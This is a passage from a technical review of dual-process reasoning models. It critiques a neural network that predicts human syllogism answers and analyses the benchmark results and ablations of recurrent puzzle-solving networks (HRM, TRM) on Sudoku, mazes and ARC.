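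Even the significant result is probably less certain than its p-value of 0.010 suggests. Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their syllogisms, so the five comparisons are not independent. Each test group also contains only 12 or 13 syllogisms.

### Design or size

The deliberation path has 2.8 times as many parameters as the intuition path, which might explain the gain. Anthony replies that the baseline has far more parameters than both paths together but did no better than the intuition path, so more parameters don't always help on this task.

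This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but extra capacity may help only up to a point. A training set of 51 syllogisms contains only about 400 independent percentages. The baseline, with 2,505 parameters, can memorise them and may then do badly on new syllogisms, while a network with 165 parameters may be too small to capture the pattern. An ordinary network of intermediate size might do better than either. Anthony's results are consistent with this, since networks with 4 and 64 hidden units scored about the same, but they are equally consistent with capacity making no difference between those sizes.

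A parameter-matched control is missing. An ordinary network with 12 hidden units has 29 × 12 + 12 = 360 parameters in its first layer and 12 × 9 + 9 = 117 in its second. The total of 477 is almost exactly the number in the deliberation path. Size would explain the whole gain if this network scored about 0.81, but if it scored about 0.72, the gain would have to come from the design of the deliberation path.

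That would still not show that a second stage helps. Apart from its size, the deliberation path differs from the other networks in having an extra layer and a gate. This arrangement is similar to a mixture of experts, in which a gate sets how much each of several small networks contributes to the answer. A mixture of experts suits tasks where different kinds of input call for different rules, and syllogisms are plausibly such a task, so it can do well here without anything like reconsidering a first answer.

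To test whether a second stage improves on a first, Anthony could pass the intuition path's answer to the deliberation path and compare this network with an equally large one whose deliberation path does not receive that answer. If the two scored the same, the first answer would not be helping.

### Where the gain falls

Anthony also argues from the kinds of answer that improved most. The correlation with human answers rose from 0.444 in the intuition path to 0.710 in the deliberation path for "nothing follows", from 0.520 to 0.779 for "No C are A", and from 0.424 to 0.587 for "Some C are not A". To reach these answers, a person may have to reject a tempting conclusion or reverse the natural order of the terms. According to mental-model theory, deliberation should matter in such cases.

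The baseline did better than the deliberation path on two of the other answers, "All A are C" and "Some A are not C". None of the networks could predict "All C are A". That answer is common for only one of the 64 pairs, so when Anthony held that pair out of training, the networks had almost no examples to learn from.

An experiment described in Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's meta-analysis weakens the link between deliberation and the answer that nothing follows. People had only ten seconds to respond to each pair of premises. On pairs with no valid conclusion, the share of people who correctly answered that nothing follows was 50, 57, 70 or 86 percent, depending on the arrangement of the terms. Some of them may have just given up, and ten seconds is long enough for a little deliberation. Still, people often give this answer quickly, so a network that predicts it well is not necessarily imitating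 slow thought.

Anthony also lists the seven syllogisms on which the error fell the most. One is the pair about architects, bankers and chefs, and another is the pair about bakers and chemists that almost nobody gets right. But three of the seven are easy, and between 78 and 90 percent of people solve them. According to mental-model theory, they are easy because a single imagined group is enough and no counterexample exists. If the deliberation path reduced the error by doing something like deliberation, it should have helped little on these three. Anthony notes that somebody still has to sort all 64 pairs by how many mental models they require and see where the error fell most.

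### Inside the deliberation path

The network is small enough to inspect. Anthony examined in detail a version trained on 51 syllogisms and tested on 13, and found that its five states had taken on different roles. One almost always favoured "Some A are not C". Another had the largest gate weight for 11 of the 13 test syllogisms, and a third did not have the largest weight for any syllogism.

To see which states mattered, Anthony removed one state at a time from the trained network and rescaled the remaining gate weights so that they again added up to 1.

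| State removed | Correlation on the 13 test syllogisms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.847 |
| State 1 (favours "Some A are not C") | 0.733 |
| State 2 | 0.738 |
| State 3 (never has the largest weight) | 0.847 |
| State 4 (usually has the largest weight) | 0.264 |
| State 5 | 0.552 |

Removing State 5 lowered the correlation by 0.296, even though it never had the largest weight on a test syllogism. This is possible because the gate blends all five states.

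The removals show that this trained network relies on some of its states much more than others. They don't show that it needed five states, because Anthony did not retrain the network after each removal, and a network trained with four from the start might have done the same work. The removals also don't show whether the states matter because they carry out deliberation or because they add capacity, since many ordinary networks would also get worse if they lost their most important units after training.

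Anthony then repeated the training with five random seeds, each of which changed both the starting weights and the choice of test syllogisms. Every run again produced a dominant state, a state that leaned towards "Some A are not C", and between one and three states that never had the largest weight. The deliberation path's gain over the intuition path ranged from 0.011 to 0.169. The states specialised even in the run with the smallest gain, where the intuition path scored 0.826, so specialised states can develop when the deliberation path has almost no advantage.

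### Rival accounts of the same answers

When Khemlani and Johnson-Laird wrote their meta-analysis, psychologists had proposed twelve theories of syllogistic reasoning. The meta-analysis scored seven of them on which answers they predict for each pair of premises. An answer counted as occurring if at least 16 percent of the participants in a study gave it. For each theory, the table shows how many of the occurring answers it predicted, how many of the non-occurring answers it correctly left out, and how often it was right overall.

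| Theory | How people answer, according to the theory | Answers predicted | Answers left out | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal models | Build a model of the premises, without seeking counterexamples | 63% | 90% | 84% |
| Conversion | Misread premises, for example taking "All A are B" to mean also "All B are A" | 44% | 93% | 83% |
| Mental models (before mReasoner) | Build a model and look for alternatives | 95% | 74% | 78% |
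| Atmosphere | Copy "some" and negation from the premises | 51% | 85% | 78% |
| PSYCOP | Apply formal rules of logic | 44% | 85% | 77% |
| Probability heuristics | Use rules of thumb about how informative each premise is | 52% | 79% | 73% |
| Matching | Copy the form of the more cautious premise | 59% | 74% | 71% |

The last column is less useful than the two middle ones because only about a fifth of the possible answers reach the 16 percent threshold. A theory that predicted no answers at all would be right about 80 percent of the time, more often than five of the seven theories. The middle columns show that the early mental-model theory predicted nearly everything that people answered, but also many things they didn't. The verbal-models theory, which doesn't use counterexamples, best balanced predicting the answers people gave against avoiding those they didn't.

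Khemlani and Johnson-Laird concluded that none of the seven theories was adequate. mReasoner later did better than all of them on the same measure, which is some evidence for combining quick rules of thumb with a search for alternatives. But the theory that had previously done best didn't include such a search, so the human answers alone aren't strong evidence for two stages.

Average answers also don't show whether individuals reason differently from one another. If 61 percent of people say that some architects are chefs and 33 percent say that nothing follows, each person might waver between the two answers, or some people might always trust their intuition while others always check it. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird fitted mReasoner separately to 20 people and sorted them into three groups. To match the best reasoners, the program had to represent larger groups of individuals and search for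 counterexamples more often than it did to match the worst. Anthony's network learns only the averages, so its two paths can't show what happens in any one person's mind.

### One process at two speeds

The two-response method records a person's answers before and after they have time to think, so it should be better at revealing a second process. *Computational models of dual system reasoning* (Purcell, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) uses such data to compare six mathematical models of reasoning. De Neys, a co-author, has argued against assuming that intuition cannot produce some answers.

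In all six models, evidence builds up over time for a logical answer and a tempting wrong one, and the first answer to reach a threshold is chosen. The simplest model runs this process twice, with the same settings for the quick response and the considered one. Other models let settings change between the two responses, such as how fast evidence builds up or how strongly one answer inhibits the other. In a third group, the changes depend on how confident the person was in the first response. Many current theories also use this confidence to explain what starts deliberation.

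Purcell and colleagues compared the models using a criterion based on closeness of fit, with a penalty for extra settings. The simplest model did best for about 70 percent of people. For a minority, the best model let confidence in the first response change the threshold for the second. The results are preliminary, and the team was still checking whether its method can recover the right settings from simulated data. Because of the penalty, the criterion can also select the simplest model when each person has answered only a few problems, even if the two responses really differ somewhat.

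*Computational Models of Dual-Process Reasoning*, a later preprint, applied six such models to the bat-and-ball problem. All six reproduced the main features of people's accuracy, response times and confidence, and even the simplest captured many of the patterns. The usual descriptions of intuition and deliberation are therefore too loose to single out one mechanism, and a model with two distinct processes can fit the data well without being right.

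Forst and Glöckner reached a similar conclusion with a different task. Their participants chose the better of two stocks on the advice of four experts, whose past success rates appeared on the screen. People told to decide intuitively took 5.6 seconds on average, and those told to reflect took 9.2. Reflection slightly raised the share of choices that agreed with a statistical standard, from 87 to 91 percent.

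The model that best described most people was a small network whose connected units are the experts and the two stocks. Activity passes back and forth between them until it settles with one stock ahead. The number of rounds predicts how long the choice takes, and the final difference between the stocks predicts how confident the person is. The network needs more rounds when the experts conflict than when they largely agree, but it uses the same connections in every round.

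This network best described 59 percent of the participants. Another 28 percent fitted a rule that adds up the advice step by step, weighted by each expert's success rate, and 13 percent fitted simpler rules. Forst and Glöckner found no significant difference between the groups in how many people fitted the explicit rules, although the group told to reflect should have contained more of them if reflection meant switching to such rules. The settling network also predicted response times and confidence better among those who reflected.

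Forst and Glöckner caution that other tasks, especially ones that require several steps in order, may call on different processes. The stock task shows people everything they need at once, and they don't have to look for a counterexample. The model's predictions of which choices would take longer agreed closely with response times averaged over all participants, but only weakly with the times of individual people (average correlation 0.25). After these predictions were taken into account, people who had been told to reflect were still slower overall. The settling process helps to explain why some choices take longer than others, but something else, perhaps double-checking, must explain the extra seconds that reflection added.

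## How two-speed recurrent networks solve Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles

Networks that repeat the same calculation can also learn to solve hard puzzles by training on correct answers, regardless of what people would answer. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the best-known example, built at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and two internal states, one of which changes less often than the other. It learned to solve very hard Sudokus and large mazes from 1,000 examples of each.

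### The case for two speeds

Wang and colleagues start from the limits of transformers with a fixed number of layers. They call written reasoning traces "a crutch", because one wrong or misplaced step can ruin the whole chain and because models need a lot of data to learn to write them. They would prefer the network to carry out the serial steps in its internal states. An ordinary recurrent network can do this in principle, but its state tends to settle after a few steps, and further steps change almost nothing.

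Higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower areas do and guide the faster processing there, while feedback connections let activity circulate repeatedly. Wang and colleagues based their remedy on this general arrangement, but they do not claim that their two modules correspond to particular brain rhythms.

They also looked for a similarity that they had not built in. In the mouse cortex, activity in higher areas varies in more independent directions than activity in lower areas. Neuroscientists measure this with the participation ratio,

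PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If ten directions vary equally and the rest not at all, PR is 10. In an HRM trained on Sudoku, PR was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one, while in an untrained copy it was about 41 for both. The trained network's ratio of 3 is close to the 2.25 measured in mice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. A single ratio from two modules could easily resemble the mouse's by coincidence, and it doesn't show that the difference helps HRM solve puzzles.

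### Fast and slow updates

HRM first converts the puzzle into lists of numbers, x. It then updates a fast state, z_L, and a slow state, z_H, each with its own four-layer transformer. The fast module repeatedly computes

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

and after n of these updates the slow module computes once

z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L).

One cycle consists of n fast updates followed by one slow update. After T cycles, an output layer produces a complete answer from the slow state. In the benchmark experiments, n and T are both 2, so the order of updates is fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow.

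The fast state begins to settle while the slow state stays fixed. The next slow update changes the fast module's input, so the fast state starts to move again. Wang and colleagues call this "hierarchical convergence" and show that it keeps the network active for many more steps than an ordinary recurrent network. But their illustration uses seven cycles of seven fast updates, and the fast state has little time to settle with two cycles of two.

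"Slow" here means only that a module's state changes less often. A slow update takes as much computation as a fast one because the two modules have the same size and structure. Both run from the beginning, and the fast module never produces an answer for the slow one to correct. Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as responsible for "abstract, deliberate reasoning", but the equations do not specify this role.

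### The refinement loop and its training

The refinement loop is the closest HRM comes to having a first pass and a second stage. The six updates form one round, which ends in a complete answer. The network can then carry both states into another round, for up to 16 rounds in total. Round 1 corresponds to the first pass and the later rounds to the second stage, although all rounds use the same weights.

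HRM learns by deep supervision, which means that the training program compares the network's answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights after every round. It then passes the two states to the next round as fixed numbers, so it does not trace an error in round 5 back to the calculations in round 4. A single puzzle can lead to 16 adjustments, the first of which trains the first round.

HRM also learns when to stop, because running sixteen rounds on every training puzzle would waste computation. It uses the slow state to estimate two values between 0 and 1, one for stopping and one for continuing. The target for stopping is 1 if the current answer is entirely correct and 0 if it isn't. The target for continuing is the larger of the two values in the next round. If the estimates are 0.4 for stopping and 0.7 for continuing, the network continues. For a random share of puzzles, the program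 also sets a minimum number of rounds, between 2 and 16, so that the network can learn what longer computation achieves.

Wang and colleagues compare this adaptive halting to the brain's switching between System 1 and System 2. De Neys's formula for starting deliberation does not include whether an answer is correct. HRM's halting signal is trained on correctness, so it could in principle detect a confident mistake. But HRM's benchmark scores do not depend on stopping at the right moment. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) notes in *Less is More* that the network halts early only in training, where it averages fewer than two rounds per Sudoku, and runs all 16 rounds on every test puzzle. In these experiments, halting early mainly lets the network train on more puzzles in the same time.

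### A shortcut in the training

Training adjusts each weight according to how the error depends on it. In a recurrent network, each update depends on all the earlier ones, so calculating this exactly requires storing every intermediate state. HRM instead uses a one-step gradient, which traces the error back through only the last slow update and the last fast update and treats everything before them as constant. The memory needed therefore stays the same however many updates the network makes.

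The justification assumes that the state has settled at a fixed point, where another update would leave it unchanged. If z* = F(z*, θ), where θ is a weight, then

dz*/dθ = (1 − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ = (1 + J + J² + …) ∂F/∂θ

where J measures how much of a small change in the state survives the next update. (In a real network J is a matrix.) The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, 1. Suppose F = 0.5z + θ. The state settles at 2θ, so the true gradient is 2, while the shortcut gives 1, which has the right sign but half the size. If J were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the true gradient would be 1.11 and the shortcut would be nearly exact.

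Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM makes only four updates before it applies the shortcut, which doesn't guarantee that it has settled. Even in the illustration with seven cycles, both states are still changing noticeably.

### One small network for both jobs

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, then built a simpler version, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The slow state in HRM, on this interpretation, is just the current answer in numerical form, because the output layer can convert it into a filled-in grid. The fast state is scratch work. TRM accordingly renames them y and z, and a single two-layer network updates both:

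z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once.

The presence of the puzzle x in the input distinguishes the two jobs, since only the first uses it. The network needs y to store its proposed answer and z to store how it reached that answer. This account requires no hierarchy or comparison with the brain. It also makes the system look much more like drafting and revising, although HRM's equations have the same form and fit the description equally well.

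TRM also differs from HRM in its training. It traces the error through all seven updates of the last cycle, so it doesn't need a fixed point. To decide when to stop, it estimates only whether the current answer is correct, so it avoids the extra run through the network that HRM needs to estimate the value of continuing. It also averages its weights during training, which makes it more stable on small datasets. Because all these things changed together, the difference between the two systems' headline scores cannot show which of them mattered.

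One round has an effective depth of T(n + 1) times the number of layers, because each of its T cycles updates the scratch state n times and the answer once.

| Network | n | T | Layers | Depth of one round | Depth of 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 | 384 |
| TRM | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 | 672 |

TRM has about a quarter of HRM's parameters but does more serial computation, because it applies 1.75 times as many layers per round, each as wide as HRM's. In training, both backpropagate errors through only a small part of this depth, 8 layers for HRM and 14 for TRM. Depth alone doesn't determine the score. When Jolicoeur-Martineau ran HRM with more updates, at a depth of 48 per round, it solved 61.6 percent of the test Sudokus, compared with 87.4 percent for TRM at a depth of 42.

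### Sudokus and mazes

Wang and colleagues compiled Sudoku-Extreme from existing collections, including puzzles that Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. They measured difficulty by how often a good solving program has to guess and backtrack. This happens an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a recent set of handmade puzzles. An answer counts only if all 81 cells are correct. The networks train on 1,000 puzzles, and Jolicoeur-Martineau tested on 423,000 others.

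Augmentation turns each training puzzle into about 1,000 more. Swapping all the 3s and 7s, for example, produces a different grid that still obeys the rules. The 1,000 examples that HRM is said to learn from are therefore the original puzzles, and the network trains on many more grids. To keep the test fair, Wang and colleagues made sure that no test puzzle is a transformed copy of a training puzzle.

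Maze-Hard has 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing, each on a 30-by-30 grid. The network has to mark the shortest route from start to goal, which is always more than 110 steps long. A valid but longer route counts as wrong. HRM answers each test Sudoku and maze once, without voting.

### ARC tasks, identifiers and votes

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few pairs of input and output grids and apply to a new input. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the solver must extract a coloured checkerboard pattern from a grey background. Solvers get two attempts, and every cell must be right.

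ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with the same format but harder rules, many of which involve several steps in order or depend on context. Vahdati and colleagues report that an average online worker solves 77 percent of the public evaluation tasks in the first version, and an average test-taker solves 60 percent of the tasks in the second.

When HRM answers an ARC puzzle, it does not see the demonstrations that a person would study to find the rule. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis by the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains how this works. The training program splits each task into separate input-output pairs and labels them with an identifier for the task. The network receives one input grid and the identifier, and learns to produce the matching output. At test time it receives the new input with the same identifier and must apply the rule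 it learned for that identifier, so it cannot attempt a task whose identifier was absent from training.

HRM trains on the demonstrations from the tasks used to test it. Its training set for ARC-AGI-1 contains 400 training tasks, 160 tasks from a similar collection called ConceptARC, and the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation tasks. The correct outputs for the test inputs stay hidden, so this is not cheating. But it does mean that HRM learns during training, in its weights, much of what a person learns while looking at a new task.

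Augmentation creates about 1,000 variants of each task by rotating, flipping and shifting the grids and swapping colours. Every variant has its own identifier. At test time HRM solves all the variants, reverses the transformations on its answers, and submits the two most common results as its two attempts.

The published parameter counts of 27 million for HRM and 7 million for TRM must leave out the table of numbers learned for the identifiers. The network learns 512 numbers for each identifier, and 960 tasks with 1,000 variants each give up to 960,000 identifiers, so the table can hold about 490 million numbers.

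### What the networks scored

The percentages in the table are from Jolicoeur-Martineau, who took the figures for HRM and the ordinary transformer from Wang and colleagues. The ARC scores are for the public evaluation sets. One version of TRM replaces attention with a simpler layer that mixes all the cells in fixed proportions.

| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
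|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

The ordinary transformer is a parameter-matched control for HRM and learned from the same examples. But it has eight layers and no adaptive halting, whereas HRM has adaptive halting and an effective depth of up to 384. The transformer's failure on Sudokus and mazes fits the theory that these puzzles need many serial steps, but it isn't evidence that HRM succeeds because of its two speeds. More data helped the transformer only a little, and it solved 16.9 percent of Sudokus after training on the full collection of 3.8 million.

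TRM's advantage over HRM is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues did not augment the mazes, while Jolicoeur-Martineau used eight rotated and reflected versions of each, which may account for some of the 11-point gain. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) later reran both systems from their official code in *Universal Reasoning Model*. HRM solved 63.9 percent of the Sudokus and TRM 66.8 percent. Most of the earlier gap disappeared, which suggests that results vary considerably from one run to the next. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored slightly higher, with 5.4 percent against 4.6 percent, but they scored one answer per task instead of two, so their ARC figures are not directly comparable with the table.

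ARC Prize tested HRM on 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks that had never been public. HRM solved 32 percent of them, compared with the 41 percent ARC Prize reports for the public tasks. HRM still trained on the hidden tasks' demonstrations, but its designers could not have adjusted the system to suit those tasks. ARC Prize considers the drop at the high end of normal variation, partly because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. It would have expected a score of 10 percent or less if HRM had only overfitted the public tasks. With only 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM solved 2 percent of 120 hidden tasks, which ARC Prize does not regard as meaningful progress.

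### Unequal comparisons with language models

HRM attracted attention largely because it appeared to beat much bigger language models. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The language models they tested solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

A general language model reads a task's demonstrations in its prompt and answers without changing its weights, whereas HRM trains on about 1,000 variants of each demonstration and then chooses its answer by a vote among about 1,000 predictions. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 tasks from the training data and trained HRM only on the demonstrations from the evaluation set, it still scored 31 percent. Most of its performance therefore comes from training on the test tasks' demonstrations. For Sudoku and for mazes, HRM had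 1,000 solved examples of a single kind of puzzle and had to learn only that kind.

Language models also have an advantage because they have already trained on vast amounts of text, which can include ARC tasks. ARC Prize (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) makes a similar point about smaller models. Training from scratch on hundreds of variants of a task requires a different kind of adaptation from adjusting a pretrained model on a dozen.

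Other small networks that train on the evaluation demonstrations are a fairer comparison for HRM and TRM. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and trains on one task at a time, solves 20 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on both the training and the evaluation puzzles, with the test outputs hidden. The run took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM.

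Vakde's transformer reaches these scores without separate fast and slow states. It writes its output grid one token at a time, which gives it extra serial steps, as a reasoning trace does for a language model, so the result doesn't show that a single pass is enough.

### Where ARC-AGI stands in late 2026

Language models have since moved far ahead. By February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues had reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, costing $7.17 and $13.62 per task, respectively. In the annual ARC Prize contest, where systems must run offline on limited hardware, the best private score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams passed 85 percent.

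*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top systems in 2026, which scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model with 176 billion parameters independently write and test programs that transform the grids. Another component then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed outputs. The system therefore drafts first and revises second, but Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than to any single component.

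Small networks have improved too, though from a much lower level. Gao and colleagues' Universal Reasoning Model, trained on the same data as HRM and TRM, scored 53.8 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with one answer per task. It runs the same four layers eight times per round, for up to 16 rounds, and has no separate slow module. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69 percent on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Recursive networks have also been useful in larger systems. According to ARC Prize, the winning entry in 2025 combined components based on TRM with a model that trained further at test time.

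The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent for that model in the standard test set-up. By December, Faisal reported, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard set-up with 81.2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same set-up and 100 percent with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. In their published form, HRM and TRM cannot attempt these games, because the games come with no demonstrations to train on.

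## Ablations that remove the fast and slow modules

HRM and TRM differ from an ordinary transformer in so many ways that their benchmark scores can't show whether a network needs a fast and a slow module. Several research groups have therefore retrained these networks with one feature removed or replaced, such as one of HRM's two modules, the difference in speed between them, or the refinement loop. Some of these changes had much larger effects than others.

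### One transformer in place of two modules

In August 2025, ARC Prize replaced both of HRM's modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, about 27 million parameters. It kept the rest of the system, including the refinement loop, the task identifiers, the augmented copies and the vote. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 35.7 percent for the transformer and 39.0 percent for HRM.

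ARC Prize points out that HRM did more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap. The two networks did equally well with a single round. HRM scored higher when both ran for more rounds, but its lead shrank at the highest numbers of rounds, as one would expect if extra computation brings diminishing returns. ARC Prize also varied how many fast and slow updates HRM makes in each round, and the score fell with either more or fewer than the published two of each. The published setting evidently suits HRM, but this doesn't show that a network needs two speeds.

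In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and its state. They doubled the fast module from four layers to eight, which kept the total number of layers the same, and let it update once per round. This network did as well as HRM or slightly better, with less computation. It applied 8 layers per round where HRM applies 24, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes on the same type of graphics card. The puzzles aren't named in the figure that reports the result, although other experiments in the paper use Sudoku.

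### What the refinement loop adds

The loop mattered much more than the modules. When ARC Prize raised the maximum number of rounds in training from one to two, HRM's score rose by 13 points, and with eight rounds it was twice as high as with one. These networks all have the same number of parameters, but one with more rounds does more computation per answer, reaches a greater effective depth and gets feedback on states it has already worked on. Any of these could explain the gain.

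A further experiment separates the loop's effect on training from its effect at test time. ARC Prize trained one HRM with up to 16 rounds and another with only one, then allowed each a single round per test puzzle. The first scored more than 15 points higher. Both did the same amount of computation at test time, so the difference must come from training.

The later rounds therefore add little. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports ARC Prize's scores as 19 percent without the loop and 39 percent with it. If the network trained on one round scored 19 percent, the first pass of the network trained with the loop scored at least 34 percent, and the other 15 rounds added at most 5 points. Someone who removed the loop and retrained the network would have measured a 20-point loss and could easily have credited all of it to deliberation.

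One possible reason is that every round uses the same weights and is trained towards the same target, the complete correct answer. Ge and colleagues compare this to the training of diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to recover a clean image from versions with different amounts of noise, and HRM learns to reach the answer from states at different stages of the work. Partly solved puzzles may therefore serve as extra training data for the first round, but ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

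Adaptive halting and voting contributed less. In ARC Prize's tests, training with the learned halting signal improved the score by only a few points over always running 16 rounds. Ge and colleagues also applied the signal at test time and found that running every round still gave the best results. Augmentation was important, but 300 copies of each task worked nearly as well as 1,000, and 30 copies came within 4 percent of the best score. Reducing the copies in training lowered the score more than reducing the predictions in the vote, so HRM's ARC score does not come mainly from having many chances to answer. Leaving the other 560 tasks out of training lowered the score by 10 points, at least twice as much as replacing the two modules did.

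### Changing one part of TRM at a time

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested TRM on Sudoku-Extreme by changing one part at a time and retraining. All versions in the table learned from the same 1,000 puzzles and their augmented copies. The depths are for a single round.

| Change to TRM | Puzzles solved (%) | Depth | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 42 | 5 million |
| HRM's method of learning when to halt | 86.1 | 42 | 5 million |
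| Separate networks for scratch work and answer | 82.4 | 42 | 10 million |
| No averaging of weights during training | 79.9 | 42 | 5 million |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer updates | 79.5 | 48 | 10 million |
| Attention instead of fixed mixing of cells | 74.7 | 42 | 7 million |
| Fewer updates per round | 73.7 | 12 | 5 million |
| HRM's one-step gradient | 56.5 | 42 | 5 million |

The version with two networks is the closest to HRM's design, and it scored 5 points lower than the version with one. Both perform the same number of updates, but the two-network version has twice as many parameters. The four-layer version, which also has 10 million parameters, scored even lower. Jolicoeur-Martineau thinks that larger networks overfit such a small set of puzzles. The two-network version's lower score may therefore come from its extra parameters rather than from separating the networks.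 The result does show that TRM doesn't need a second network.

A difference of 5 points may also be partly chance. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained TRM twice with slightly different settings from the original, changing only the random seed between the two runs. The two networks solved 88.4 and 88.1 percent of the puzzles at their best, but both got worse late in training and finished at 70.0 and 84.6 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports only one score for each version, so the small differences in the table are less reliable than the large ones.

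Using the one-step gradient causes the largest drop, 31 points. This version performs the same sequence of updates as TRM at test time and differs only in training, where it traces each error back through the last two updates instead of the last seven. With this change, TRM scores about the same as HRM, which solved 55.0 percent. Much of TRM's advantage therefore seems to come from better training of the repeated computation.

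The amount of computation also matters. Cutting the depth of a TRM round from 42 layers to 12 lowered the score by 14 points. But extra depth did not bring HRM up to TRM's level. Jolicoeur-Martineau ran seven versions of HRM, the deepest with 168 layers per round, and the best solved 62.3 percent. A TRM with only three updates per round solved 63.2 percent. TRM scored highest at 42 layers per round and slightly lower at greater depths.

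A separate test varied the number of states. TRM solved 87.4 percent of the puzzles with two states, one for the answer and one for the scratch work. With both in a single state and the same number of updates, it solved 71.9 percent. With six states for the scratch work, it solved 77.6 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau takes these results as support for keeping exactly two states. However, the single-state version has no slowly changing state, so this ablation removes the second speed as well as the second state.

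### Shared and separate modules at equal size

In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared one shared module with two separate ones at the same total number of parameters. Both versions had a fast and a slow state and the same training settings. The tests included Sudoku, mazes, ARC and two new tasks. In the Game of Life task, a network receives a grid of live and dead cells and a number k, and must produce the grid after k applications of Conway's rules. In the arithmetic task, it receives the numbers in a calculation and its result, and must fill in the missing operators.

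The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules had a small advantage on Sudoku and Game of Life. On arithmetic there was almost no difference. Even this comparison isn't fully controlled, because if two modules split the same total number of weights, each update uses about half as many and does about half the computation, unless the designers add updates to compensate. Still, sharing one module did no clear harm on any task, as it should have if separate modules were essential to this kind of reasoning.

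Some training details had very large effects. In eight runs on arithmetic, Shakhvalieva and colleagues kept the network's computation the same and changed only which of the last updates they traced errors through. On calculations whose results were larger than any in training, the best score was 71.2 percent with one choice and 17.9 percent with another. On Game of Life, accuracy on new kinds of examples was 63.2 percent when the hardware processed 8,192 examples at once. Accuracy fell to 37.7 percent when it processed them in four smaller batches and added up the adjustments, a change that should make little difference in principle. Someone comparing two designs with different training code could mistake such an effect for a benefit of the design.

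Shakhvalieva and colleagues also trained a control without recurrence, a transformer that answers after a single pass. Their own model, in the last column, has one shared module and two states.

| Task | No recurrence | HRM | Shared module, two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3 | 50.0 | 98.4 |
| Mazes | 8.0 | 71.1 | 84.7 |
| Arithmetic, results in the training range | 78.5 | 92.0 | 96.3 |
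| Arithmetic, larger results | 7.5 | 13.8 | 71.2 |
| Game of Life, same range of steps as in training | 8.2 | 5.0 | 66.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1, one answer | 30.8 | 32.0 | 53.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, two answers | 33.5 | 40.3 | 59.5 |

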